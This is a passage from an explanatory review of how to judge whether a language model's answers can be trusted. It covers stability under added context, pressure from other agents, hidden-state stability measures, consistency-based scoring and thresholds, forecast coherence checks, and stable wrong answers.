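Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found that neutral text does exactly this. They put long strings of invented words, made from random letters, before questions from four benchmarks. Each model answered a question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it, using ten different strings of about 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments). For question $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the accuracy with the text minus the accuracy without it. The instability over $N$ questions is the average size of the change, whatever its direction:

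$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% on one question and rises from 40% to 80% on another, overall accuracy does not change, but the instability is 40 points. Some instability would appear by chance because 20 replies are a small sample, so the researchers estimated that amount from the replies without added text and subtracted it.

They also measured the average drop on the tenth of questions that suffered most. The table gives each model's largest value on any of the four benchmarks, in percentage points:

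| Model | Change in overall accuracy | Instability | Drop on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

Overall accuracy barely changed for the two GPT models, but even GPT-5.5 became noticeably worse at some questions and better at others. A correct answer can therefore fail a neutral-context test, and a wrong answer can become correct.

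Resampling can partly predict these changes. Accuracy tended to change more on questions where it was already uncertain without the added text, but the correlation was only 0.21. Uncertainty barely predicted whether the text would help or hurt. The affected questions also differed between models. On one benchmark, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so stability in one model doesn't predict stability in another.

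A changed answer doesn't always mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, an automated analysis found that 62% of the errors the text introduced in GPT-5.4's answers were calculation mistakes, which a model can make even when it understands the problem. On SimpleQA, by contrast, 96% of the new errors were false facts.

These results probably overstate the instability a user would see with C3. Instability tended to grow with the length of the added text, and 10,000 tokens is far longer than a sentence of 5 to 15 words. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning or set it as low as possible. More reasoning reduced the instability but didn't remove it.

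### Putting pressure on correct answers

Misleading context has much larger effects. In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model from 2025, had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. They then showed the model a conversation in which several other AI agents gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when the other agents gave that name.

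Resampling gives all 995 answers a perfect score, so it couldn't have predicted which ones would survive. Xu and colleagues tried to predict this with linked questions. Their score, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, combines how often the model answers the target question correctly with how often it answers related questions correctly:

$$S = f_0 \times (f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots \times f_m)^{1/m}$$

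Here $f_0$ is the share of correct replies to the target question, and $f_1$ to $f_m$ are the shares for the $m$ related questions. Suppose a model always gets the target question right and answers three related questions correctly 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. The score is 1.0 times the cube root of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.71. An ordinary average of the related questions would give 0.73. The difference is larger when one result is very low, and the score is 0 if the model never answers one of the related questions correctly.

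The researchers applied the score to 2,000 facts, divided equally among science, the arts, social science and sport. Each fact had about eight related questions, which covered attributes of the correct answer, its consequences, and details that set it apart from similar people or things. A language model wrote the questions, other models checked them, and at least two of three human experts had to approve each one. The tested models answered each related question ten times in separate prompts.

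For the main experiments, Xu and colleagues kept only the target answers that a model had given correctly every time. They ranked these by score and compared the top 35% with the bottom 35% under two kinds of pressure. In one, other agents either gave a wrong answer or discussed true facts about it. In the other, the prompt presented similar material as coming from sources that ranged from friends to academic papers. Accuracy was between 99% and 100% beforehand and fell by these percentages:

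| Model | Other agents: high scores | Other agents: low scores | Quoted sources: high scores | Quoted sources: low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% | 12.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% | 14.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 22.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 19.3% |

Answers with high scores held up better in every comparison, by roughly 8 to 11 points, but even the high-scoring groups lost between 11% and 19% of their accuracy.

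These results show which correct answers last, but they can't be used to tell correct answers from wrong ones, because every answer in the comparison was correct to begin with. The study didn't put wrong answers under the same pressure, and they might have held up just as well. It therefore provides only one of the two pass rates that the Bayes calculation needs, and calculating the score requires an answer key.

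Familiarity may also explain part of the difference. When another language model rated how well known the facts were from 1 to 10, the typical high-scoring fact was rated about 7 and the typical low-scoring fact about 4. The high-scoring facts were also easier. A model has probably seen a famous fact many times in training, along with many related facts, so fame could produce both a high score and a firm answer. Separating the effect of fame from that of the score would require comparing facts that are equally well known.

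### Comparing the replies instead of marking them

A case described by Xu and colleagues suggests that a user who has no answer key and compares a model's replies with each other could come to doubt a correct answer. The model always correctly named Queen Emma as the co-founder of the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii. In a separate prompt, it answered "no" when asked whether Emma is remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii. The wording may have caused the mismatch, since "Emma" could be almost anyone in a fresh session.

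The answer was fragile, though. The researchers asked the target question again after an exchange that truthfully described Queen Victoria as a British monarch. That exchange had nothing to do with Hawaii or hospitals, but the model now named Victoria as the co-founder. A mismatch between linked replies may therefore be a useful warning that an answer will change easily, even when it is right.

A few questions might be enough for such a warning. When Xu and colleagues calculated the score from a random fifth of the related questions (about two per fact), high-scoring answers still held up better than low-scoring ones. They again used marked replies, and didn't test whether agreement alone would work as well.

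### Reducing the effect of pressure

Accuracy was markedly higher when five agents gave the wrong answer and one gave the right one than when all six were wrong, wherever the correct agent appeared in the conversation. This resembles the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people were less likely to follow a mistaken majority if one other person disagreed with it. So a model's answer after reading several sources may depend on whether those sources all agree, as well as on the model's own knowledge.

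Asking the model to reconsider its reply in a second turn also helped. When other agents pressured Qwen3-30B, this reduced the accuracy loss on its low-scoring answers from 28.8% to 16.0%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer was less dependable. It increased the loss on Qwen2.5-32B's low-scoring answers from 25.7% to 31.6%, possibly because the reasoning gave the model more chances to build on the misleading text. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gap between high- and low-scoring answers did not clearly shrink as models grew, up to 72 billion parameters.

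The researchers measured accuracy only on replies that named an answer, and they recorded refusals under pressure separately. Qwen3-30B Thinking declined to answer more often on low-scoring facts, which is arguably the right response when a model's knowledge is weak and the context conflicts with it.

Training can also make answers more resistant. Xu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts it had not known, and trained it to give the same answers whether or not it saw surrounding text. Under pressure, its accuracy on these facts was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. But the training rewards the model for keeping its answer, so it could make a false answer equally resistant. If developers trained models this way on a large scale, surviving a change of context would become weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

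### Measuring stability inside the model

Two studies from autumn 2026 looked for stability in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Users of ChatGPT or Claude can't do this because they can't access those states. The studies are relevant to the check because they test whether firm answers have something in common inside the model.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) builds on the idea from the philosophy of knowledge that a belief is stable if it remains likely given the other things one accepts or leaves open. In the paper's example, a model gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The claim about Oslo is then less secure than the claim about Paris, although the two look equally strong when considered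 separately.

To measure this, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states and estimates whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. They used the probe on single statements and then on sentences of the form "Given $x$, $P$", where $P$ is the belief and $x$ is another statement that the model doesn't reject. The stability of $P$ is

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

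The threshold $t$ is the lowest probability that the probe gave to any single statement it classed as a belief. If a belief's probability stays above $t$ alongside 88 of 100 other statements, its stability is 0.88. Most statements in a list of city locations are irrelevant to each other, so the measure resembles a test of neutral context with a few conflicting statements included.

Across 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, typical stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in stability. The same statements also tended to be unusually fragile across models. With invented words, by contrast, the affected questions differed between models. One reason may be that Dies and colleagues gave every model statements from the same lists, so a statement with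 a close rival in the list would look fragile in all of them.

The researchers then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability and had a simulated user challenge each one. The model's confidence moved more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, typically between 0.01 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and often uncertain, with only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals entirely above zero. Any movement counted, including a rise in confidence, so the result doesn't show that the less stable answers changed more often.

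The experiment didn't test whether stable beliefs are more likely to be true. Dies and colleagues point out that a wrong judgement that resists all counterevidence would be highly stable but unreliable, and they advise against treating stability as a score to maximise.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to addressing accuracy in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* Their "correctness-stability hypothesis" is that an initially correct answer is more likely to stay correct if the hidden state behind it changes little when the question is asked in another way. They tested 16 open models on 4,411 facts and mathematics problems, varying the wording, format, surrounding text and language to produce 76,766 queries. In one case, a model correctly said that the municipality of Acolman is in Mexico, but said it was in Pakistan when the context changed.

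For each question, the researchers recorded the hidden state just before the model began its answer. They removed the shifts that affected all questions alike, such as the general effect of switching to another language, and measured how far the state still moved. Dividing that movement by the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind gives a drift $d$, and the stability score for the item is essentially

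$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

A score of 0.5 means the hidden state moved by the distance between two different facts. A second score measures, for groups of questions, whether facts that are close together under one form of the question stay close under another.

To test the hypothesis, Shi and colleagues calculated the scores from some kinds of variation and measured accuracy on a kind they had left out. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B initially answered correctly, later accuracy was 83.8% for those with stable hidden states and 66.3% for the rest. For groups of questions, the figures were 90.1% and 65.8%. The group result may partly reflect the type of question, since some types are easier to answer in any form.

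The hidden states added little to what simpler information could predict. A classifier given the model, the type of fact and the way the question had changed gained only 1.2 AUROC points at predicting changed answers when drift was added as an input. Average scores suggest that this is because much of the drift is unrelated to the answer. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B had a stability of about 0.41, which corresponds to drift well beyond the distance between two different facts, but its accuracy across the variations was 81%.

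Another experiment shows that hidden states do carry the answer in some form. The researchers replaced the late hidden state in altered queries with the one from the original question. The model then produced the target answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the replacement came from a different fact of the same kind.

Like the stress tests by Xu and colleagues, the main comparison starts from correct answers and measures whether they last. A more stable model can be much less accurate. On the mathematics problems, Gemma 3 1B had a stability of 0.68 and an accuracy of 2%, while Qwen2.5-32B had a stability of 0.57 and an accuracy of 76%.

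## Scoring the replies and deciding whether to trust the answer

The user has to judge whether the replies agree, combine them if there are several, and decide how much agreement is enough. These choices determine how many wrong answers the check accepts and how many correct ones it rejects. The earlier example of 1,000 answers, 700 of them correct, can show the effect of each choice. One follow-up passed 750 answers, of which 84% were correct, and flagged 250, of which 180 were wrong.

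### Judging whether two replies agree

A program can compare numbers and dates directly, but for free text researchers use either a language model or a smaller classifier that decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the two did about equally well at sorting answers by meaning. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues audited a classifier of this kind on short factual answers in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) and found it 94% accurate. Most of its mistakes involved refusals, where it treated differently worded versions of "I don't know" as different answers.

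Most of these judges decide whether two answers mean the same thing, which is the right test for resampling but too strict for linked questions. A judging prompt in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) treats "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" as different answers about Barack Obama's birthplace. Both are true, so a check with linked questions should count them as agreeing. The judge may also need a fact that neither reply contains. For example, it must know that Christmas Eve is the day before Christmas to see that "Thursday" for one fits "Friday" for the other. Working out which replies would fit before asking the question, as *Cross-Examiner* does, is therefore safer, because the judge then only has to compare the reply with a list.

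Suppose the judge in the example misreads 6% of the pairs, in both directions. The answers that pass are still 83% correct. But the check now flags 280 answers instead of 250, and only 63% of those are wrong, down from 72%. The errors affect the flagged group more because few correct answers really disagree, so wrongly flagging a small number of them noticeably lowers that percentage.

A refusal to answer a follow-up question neither agrees nor disagrees with the original answer. Counting it as disagreement penalises a cautious model, but ignoring it discards a possible sign that the model knows little about the subject. A user who has some answers marked right or wrong can decide how to score refusals by comparing how often they follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones.

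### Combining several replies

Suppose the user asks three follow-ups, each with the same agreement rates as before. If they are independent, each agreement multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.25 and each disagreement divides them by 6. Three agreements raise the odds from 7 to 3 to about 27 to 1, or a 96% chance that the answer is correct.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that 100 of the 300 wrong answers are false beliefs the model has stored as if they were facts, and that these always pass. The other 200 are guesses that pass 10% of the time. A single follow-up can't distinguish this case from the first one, because 120 wrong answers pass in both. With three follow-ups, the results are very different:

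| Follow-ups that agree | Answers, if independent | Share correct | Answers, with stored false beliefs | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 1% | 146 | under 1% |
| 1 | 148 | 13% | 68 | 28% |
| 2 | 256 | 66% | 176 | 97% |
| 3 | 530 | 96% | 610 | 84% |

With stored false beliefs, an answer that passes all three follow-ups is 84% likely to be correct, the same as when only one is asked. The only effect of the two extra questions is that another 120 correct answers are rejected. An answer with one mismatch is now more reliable than an answer with none, because correct answers sometimes fail a follow-up, while in this example the stored false beliefs never do and so all end up in the bottom row.

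Real cases are unlikely to be this clear-cut, but a user with labelled examples can test whether the follow-ups are independent. If they are, and 40% of wrong answers pass each of the three, about 6% of wrong answers should pass all three, compared with 33% in the example with stored beliefs.

Adding a different kind of evidence doesn't always help either. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) combines resampling with a measure of how consistently a model ranks its own lines of reasoning. The combination helped on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning. On HotpotQA, which mostly requires finding facts, resampling alone scored 0.839 with a Claude model and the combination scored 0.742.

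### Setting a threshold

The user must then decide how many agreements an answer needs. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a simple method that uses a set of questions with known answers. For each possible threshold $t$, count the mistakes of both kinds:

$$E(t) = \text{correct answers withheld} + \text{wrong answers given}$$

If both mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is the one with the lowest total. If the three follow-ups in the example are independent, requiring all three to agree withholds 190 correct answers and lets 19 wrong ones through, for a total of 209. Requiring two withholds 20 correct answers and lets 106 wrong ones through, for a total of about 125. Requiring only one gives a total of 236, so two is the best threshold. If giving a wrong answer is more than about twice as bad as withholding a correct one, as it would be for a drug dose, requiring all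 three is better.

A user may instead want a limit on errors, such as no more than 5% of accepted answers being wrong. A good AUROC can't provide this. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that ranking errors well doesn't guarantee any particular error rate among accepted answers.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets the limit using a confidence interval around the error rate in the labelled sample. With 100 labelled answers, about 53 would pass the three-agreement rule, and perhaps two of those would be wrong, an error rate of 3.8%. But with so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as 11% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 labelled answers, that upper limit drops to just over 5%. Someone who tries many thresholds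 on the same sample and keeps the best one needs a further correction, because that threshold may have done well by chance.

Such guarantees hold only if later questions resemble the labelled ones. If the user moves on to harder questions and the model gets only 30% of them right, the share of wrong answers among those that pass all three follow-ups rises from 4% to 17%, even if the agreement rates stay the same.

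The guarantee in *Pause and Reflect* (2026) limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. The three-agreement rule has an error rate of 1.9% by that measure, but 3.6% of the answers the user sees are wrong. A system that always abstains would have an error rate of zero, as the paper acknowledges.

### Counting the calls

Asking three follow-ups about each of 1,000 answers takes 3,000 calls to the model, and up to 3,000 more if a language model judges every reply. If the rule requires all three replies to agree with the answer, the user can stop at the first disagreement, which reduces the follow-ups to 2,365. But the questions must then be sent one at a time, so the user waits longer.

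The first follow-up is usually the most efficient. In the independent case, it catches 180 wrong answers for 1,000 calls and rejects 70 correct ones. Continuing to three follow-ups catches another 101 wrong answers, but takes 1,365 more calls and rejects another 120 correct answers. With stored false beliefs, the extra calls catch only about 20 more wrong answers and reject just as many correct ones. In that case, it would make more sense to look up some of the answers instead.

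### Training a predictor on the replies

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, avoid choosing a rule by hand. They ask the model about 50 yes-or-no questions after each answer, with the target question and answer in view, and record the probability of "yes" for each one. They then train a simple predictor on answers already marked right or wrong:

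$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_d z_d)}}$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_d$ are the probabilities of "yes". Training chooses the weights $w_1$ to $w_d$ and the constant $b$. A question to which the model replies "yes" more often after correct answers gets a positive weight, and a question whose replies are unrelated to correctness gets a weight near zero. The predictor also uses the model's confidence before and after seeing its answer and, for multiple-choice questions, the probability of each option.

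Few of the follow-ups are linked questions. Some ask about the answer in general terms, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?", and others have nothing to do with it, such as "Can you create images?" No reply to these could contradict the target answer. The predictor uses any statistical pattern in the replies, even one that makes no sense to a person. When the researchers replaced the questions with unrelated sentences, including one about wind whispering through an ancient forest, the predictor usually did worse but still got some information from the replies.

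The table compares the predictor's AUROC with that of two simpler methods. The datasets cover general knowledge (Natural Questions), reading comprehension (SQuAD), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (Code Contests).

| Dataset | Model | Trained predictor | Resampling | "Do you think your answer is correct?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama 3 70B | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
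| SQuAD | Llama 3 70B | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o mini | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Code Contests | GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The predictor did much better than resampling with Llama, but with GPT-4o mini, resampling did slightly better on both question-answering datasets. The amount of training data doesn't explain the difference, because both models had 1,000 labelled examples per dataset. The predictor was clearly better on mathematics and programming, although resampling may be a weak baseline there, since it looks for identical answers and two correct programs seldom match word for word.

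The comparison with resampling is also uncertain for Llama. The paper gives resampling an AUROC of 0.63 for this model on Natural Questions, but reports 0.83 in a separate test. A column is probably mislabelled, because 0.83 also appears elsewhere in the paper as the score for a method that uses the model's own probabilities.

The main drawback is the need for labelled data, with up to 5,000 examples per dataset for the smaller Llama models. A predictor can be reused, but it loses accuracy. When Sam and colleagues tested one on a different dataset or a larger Llama model, its AUROC was 6 to 11 points lower than with matching training data, though it still did better than the alternatives. Pedapati and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, found that predictors trained for one model also worked for others on the same dataset, which suggests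 that a user might not need new labels for every new model.

The follow-up questions take little time because each reply is one word and the questions can run at the same time. With Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, all 50 follow-ups took 0.89 seconds per answer and gave an AUROC of 0.95, while ten took 0.17 seconds and gave about 0.90. If a model doesn't provide the probability of "yes", a user can estimate it by asking each question repeatedly. In a test with GPT-3.5, this lowered the AUROC by less than two points, but repeating 50 questions ten times requires 500 calls per answer.

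### Checking probabilities

Some answers are probabilities, such as a forecast that a candidate has a 60% chance of winning an election. You can't check that forecast against the result before the election, but you can check whether it is consistent with the model's other forecasts. Suppose the model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance. Someone who relied on both forecasts would consider 60 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the first candidate wins, and the same for the second. Buying both bets would cost $1.20 and pay back at most $1, so the buyer would lose at least 20 cents whoever won.

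Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this guaranteed profit into a score. They wrote ten rules that related forecasts should follow and measured how much a trader could be sure of making from each violation. For an event with probability $p$ and its opposite with probability $q$, the score is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

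If $p$ and $q$ add up to 1, the score is 0. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the smallest violation worth counting. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss the correct total by ten points, but they score 0.057 because a small error matters more when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%.

Their strictest-looking rules were not always the most useful. The researchers compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better for both measures, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate. These are the results for four of the ten rules:

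| Rule | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one question get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) × P(B, given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |

To apply the last rule, a user could ask for the chance that a bill passes the lower house, the chance that it passes the upper house if it passes the lower, and the chance that it passes both. If the first two answers are 50% and 60%, the third should be 30%. A forecaster can satisfy the first two rules, but not this one, by giving every event a 50% chance.

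Each data point is a whole forecasting system, so these correlations have the same weakness as Madhwal and colleagues' correlation of 0.98. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the result arises partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

Some violations may be random noise. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the rule about opposites on more than half of the questions, but it broke the rule about wording roughly as often. Averaging several forecasts for each question would remove some of this noise. Models can also do much better. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* that most models scored very well on two similar rules when forecasting several outcomes of the same event, such as whether bitcoin would end the year above $200,000 or above $220,000.

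### Correcting inconsistent forecasts

As with other answers, an inconsistency doesn't show which forecast is wrong. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of a model that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least one point at 40% and by at least five points at 50%. Winning by at least five points can't be more likely than winning by at least one. Setting both to 45% is the smallest change that removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it worse.

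Paleka and colleagues tried correcting forecasts automatically and got more consistency on the rules they corrected for, but no reliable gain in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues had more success by using the reasoning behind each forecast. They had GPT-5.1 search the web and forecast groups of related events, then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and explanations in a group and revise the probabilities. On nearly 1,600 questions from mid-2026, they compared this with other methods:

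| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "B is at least as likely as A" |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have an untrained language model reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Combine ten forecasts of the same event | −6.6% | −53% |
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |

The two methods that removed every violation either improved accuracy the least or reduced it. Without the explanations, the trained model's gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the benefit came from comparing the reasons rather than the numbers. Repeating the same question ten times produced about 70% of the full gain without related questions or training. For someone who can't train a model, repetition is probably the better use of model calls.

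### Comparing confidence in related questions

The same logic applies to a model's confidence in factual answers. Finding the river that runs through the capital of Hungary requires two facts, that the capital is Budapest and that the Danube runs through Budapest. A model should be at least as confident that the Danube runs through Budapest as it is in its answer to the full question. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) call this requirement entailment monotonicity in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*.

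Each question was asked 16 times, and the model's confidence was the share of replies that gave the most common answer. If 14 of 16 replies to the full question are "the Danube" but only 10 of 16 give that answer when the question names Budapest, confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.63 and the model has broken the rule. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters broke it on 31% of the questions.

Chance could account for many of these violations. If a model's true confidence is 80% on both questions, two sets of 16 replies will differ in the wrong direction about 41% of the time. The researchers argue that the violations are real because inconsistencies grew when they drew more samples, but they report that growth for a different test, in which they reworded the question. The size of the drop in confidence is therefore more informative than the number of violations.

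The rule also has an exception that the researchers don't allow for. Suppose Bea wrote a certain novel, but a model is confident that Anna wrote it and that Anna was born in Norway. When asked where the novel's author was born, the model will confidently answer Norway. When asked the easier question of where Bea was born, it may have no confident answer. The model is wrong about the author, but it isn't incoherent for it to be less sure of Bea's birthplace. The rule holds only when the model already accepts the intermediate answer, so a user should check that first.

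A model can also pass by being overconfident. When the researchers had the Qwen model state its confidence instead, the stated confidence was nearly always close to certainty, and violations fell to about 5%. But on a set of short factual questions, stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56, compared with 0.83 for the share of matching replies). Matta and colleagues don't report whether answers that broke the rule were more often wrong, so the study gives no rate for a calculation like the one for the 1,000 answers.

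### Philosophical questions

Consistency would be especially useful on questions that have no answer key. People disagree about whether insects are conscious, but they can agree that a model should give the same answer when the question is reworded. They can also agree on some links between questions. For example, evidential decision theory, a theory of rational choice, recommends taking only one of the two boxes in a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A model should therefore be at least as confident that taking one box is right as it is that the theory is correct. It could be more confident, because other theories might recommend the same choice.

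Caspar Oesterheld, who studies decision theory and AI, ran a small experiment to test whether models that are more consistent on such questions are also more competent. He used a dataset in which models rate critiques of arguments, and measured competence by how often each model ranked pairs of critiques in the wrong order. He measured consistency by how much each model's ratings changed when critiques were slightly reworded, using 398 rewordings he had approved.

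Ratings vary from one run to the next, so the averages for two wordings will differ even if the wording has no effect. Oesterheld corrected for this by subtracting the difference he would expect from chance:

$$\text{inconsistency} = (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2 - \frac{s_x^2 + s_y^2}{n}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average ratings for the two wordings, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances, and $n$ is the number of ratings for each wording (between 20 and 40). He also divided the result by how much the model's ratings varied across the whole dataset, because otherwise a model that gave every critique the same rating would look perfectly consistent.

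Across 32 models, those with less consistent ratings also made more ranking errors. The correlation was 0.38 excluding one extremely inconsistent model and 0.19 including it. Differences in general ability could explain the link, so the study also compared 116 combinations of instructions and temperature for a single model, GPT-5 Nano, and found a correlation of 0.24. With an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, the correlation was close to zero.

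A correlation of 0.24 means consistency accounts for about 6% of the variation in ranking errors. That may be enough to help a developer choose between sets of instructions after many measurements, but it is far too weak to justify trusting a single philosophical answer. The experiment also tested only rewording. Questions linked by an argument, like the one about Newcomb's problem, might reveal more, because a model has to follow the argument to answer them consistently.

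### A screening question followed by repetition

*A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* (2026), which an engineering manager posted on the online forum LessWrong, combines a related question with resampling. The procedure has two steps:

1. **Screen the topic.** Ask a simple related question with web search switched off. If the model declines to answer, don't trust it on that topic.
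2. **Repeat the target question.** Switch web search on and ask it several times in separate sessions. The more the answers vary, the less accurate they are likely to be.

The test covered eight sports leagues, from the American National Football League to the Finnish women's basketball league. The target question was how many hours of play each league had in the season ending in 2023, including playoffs but not overtime. Four models (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast) answered it five times per league in each of two runs, for a total of 320 answers. The screening question was what the winning team scored in the final game, and it was repeated for five different seasons, for another 320 answers.

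The author averaged each set of five answers, which left 64 data points, and compared accuracy with stability:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{answer} - \text{truth}|}{\text{truth}} \qquad\qquad \text{stability} = 1 - \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}}$$

Stability accounted for 94% of the variation in accuracy (an R² of 0.94). The figure rose to 99.5% after the author removed 12 points for which the model had declined to answer the screening question. Models' stated confidence in their answers accounted for only 2%.

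These figures are much less impressive than they look, because both measures come from the same five answers. Suppose the true total is 1,000 hours and four of the five answers are right. If the fifth is 700, average accuracy is 94% and stability is about 86%. If the fifth is 400, they fall to 88% and 70%. One bad answer lowers both measures, so arithmetic partly explains why they are closely related. This happens when most answers are nearly right, as they were in the test, where 93% were within 10% of the truth.

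Averaging also doesn't show whether a user can trust the most common answer. In both of those cases, four of the five answers are exactly right, so a user who took the most common one would make no mistake, but the procedure would predict lower accuracy for the second set. The author never measured how often the most common answer was correct, or whether stability could separate right answers from wrong ones.

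The screen addressed a real problem. In some of the least-known leagues, a model guessed the number of games and gave roughly the same wrong answer every time. Removing the leagues on which models had declined to answer eliminated several of these cases. This explains much of the rise from 0.94 to 0.995, but the removed points are also the ones for which a user most needs an estimate, and the screen provides only a warning.

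The filter works only with models that sometimes decline to answer. Gemini 3 Flash always guessed, even about seasons after its training data ended, so it passed every time. The filter did not check whether the replies were correct. This saves the user from looking them up, but a model that invents a score also passes. Checking the replies for correctness would be an obvious improvement, since final scores are easy to find.

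The author developed the procedure on half of the data and tested it on the other half, where its predictions of average accuracy were off by at most 3.6%. But the second half used the same leagues and target question, and Grok was the only new model. The results therefore show that the pattern repeats for one kind of numerical question about sport. They provide little evidence about questions answered with a name, an explanation, or yes or no, and the formulas for accuracy and stability don't apply to those questions.

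## Wrong answers that pass the check

If a model makes the same mistake every time, its replies agree and the check accepts them. Extra follow-ups don't help if the answers all depend on that mistake, as the earlier calculation with stored false beliefs showed. Researchers have studied these stable wrong answers mostly by repeating or rewording the target question, so there is less evidence about how often related follow-up questions would expose them.

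### Why a model repeats a mistake

The obvious cause is a false claim that is common in the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text inevitably contains errors and half-truths. Removing them would not prevent every wrong answer, because the paper also shows that training would produce some errors even from flawless text.

A model may also handle a whole type of question badly. Ding gave GPT-4.1 48 graduate-level science questions with four options each, first in the original order and then in two shuffled orders. The model's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 56% of the questions, compared with 35% for GPT-4.1 mini. Both models chose the last option only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Shuffling the options can reveal this bias, which stays hidden when the question is repeated with the options in the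 same order.

A third cause is misreading the question. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry problem that four models from different families all answered with 1,900 kilojoules per mole. The answer key gave 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which is the same quantity in another unit. If a user who needed the figure per gram asked how many kilojoules two moles would give, the model would reply 3,800, which fits its first answer but wouldn't reveal the misreading. Asking the model which unit the question calls for would be more likely to expose it.

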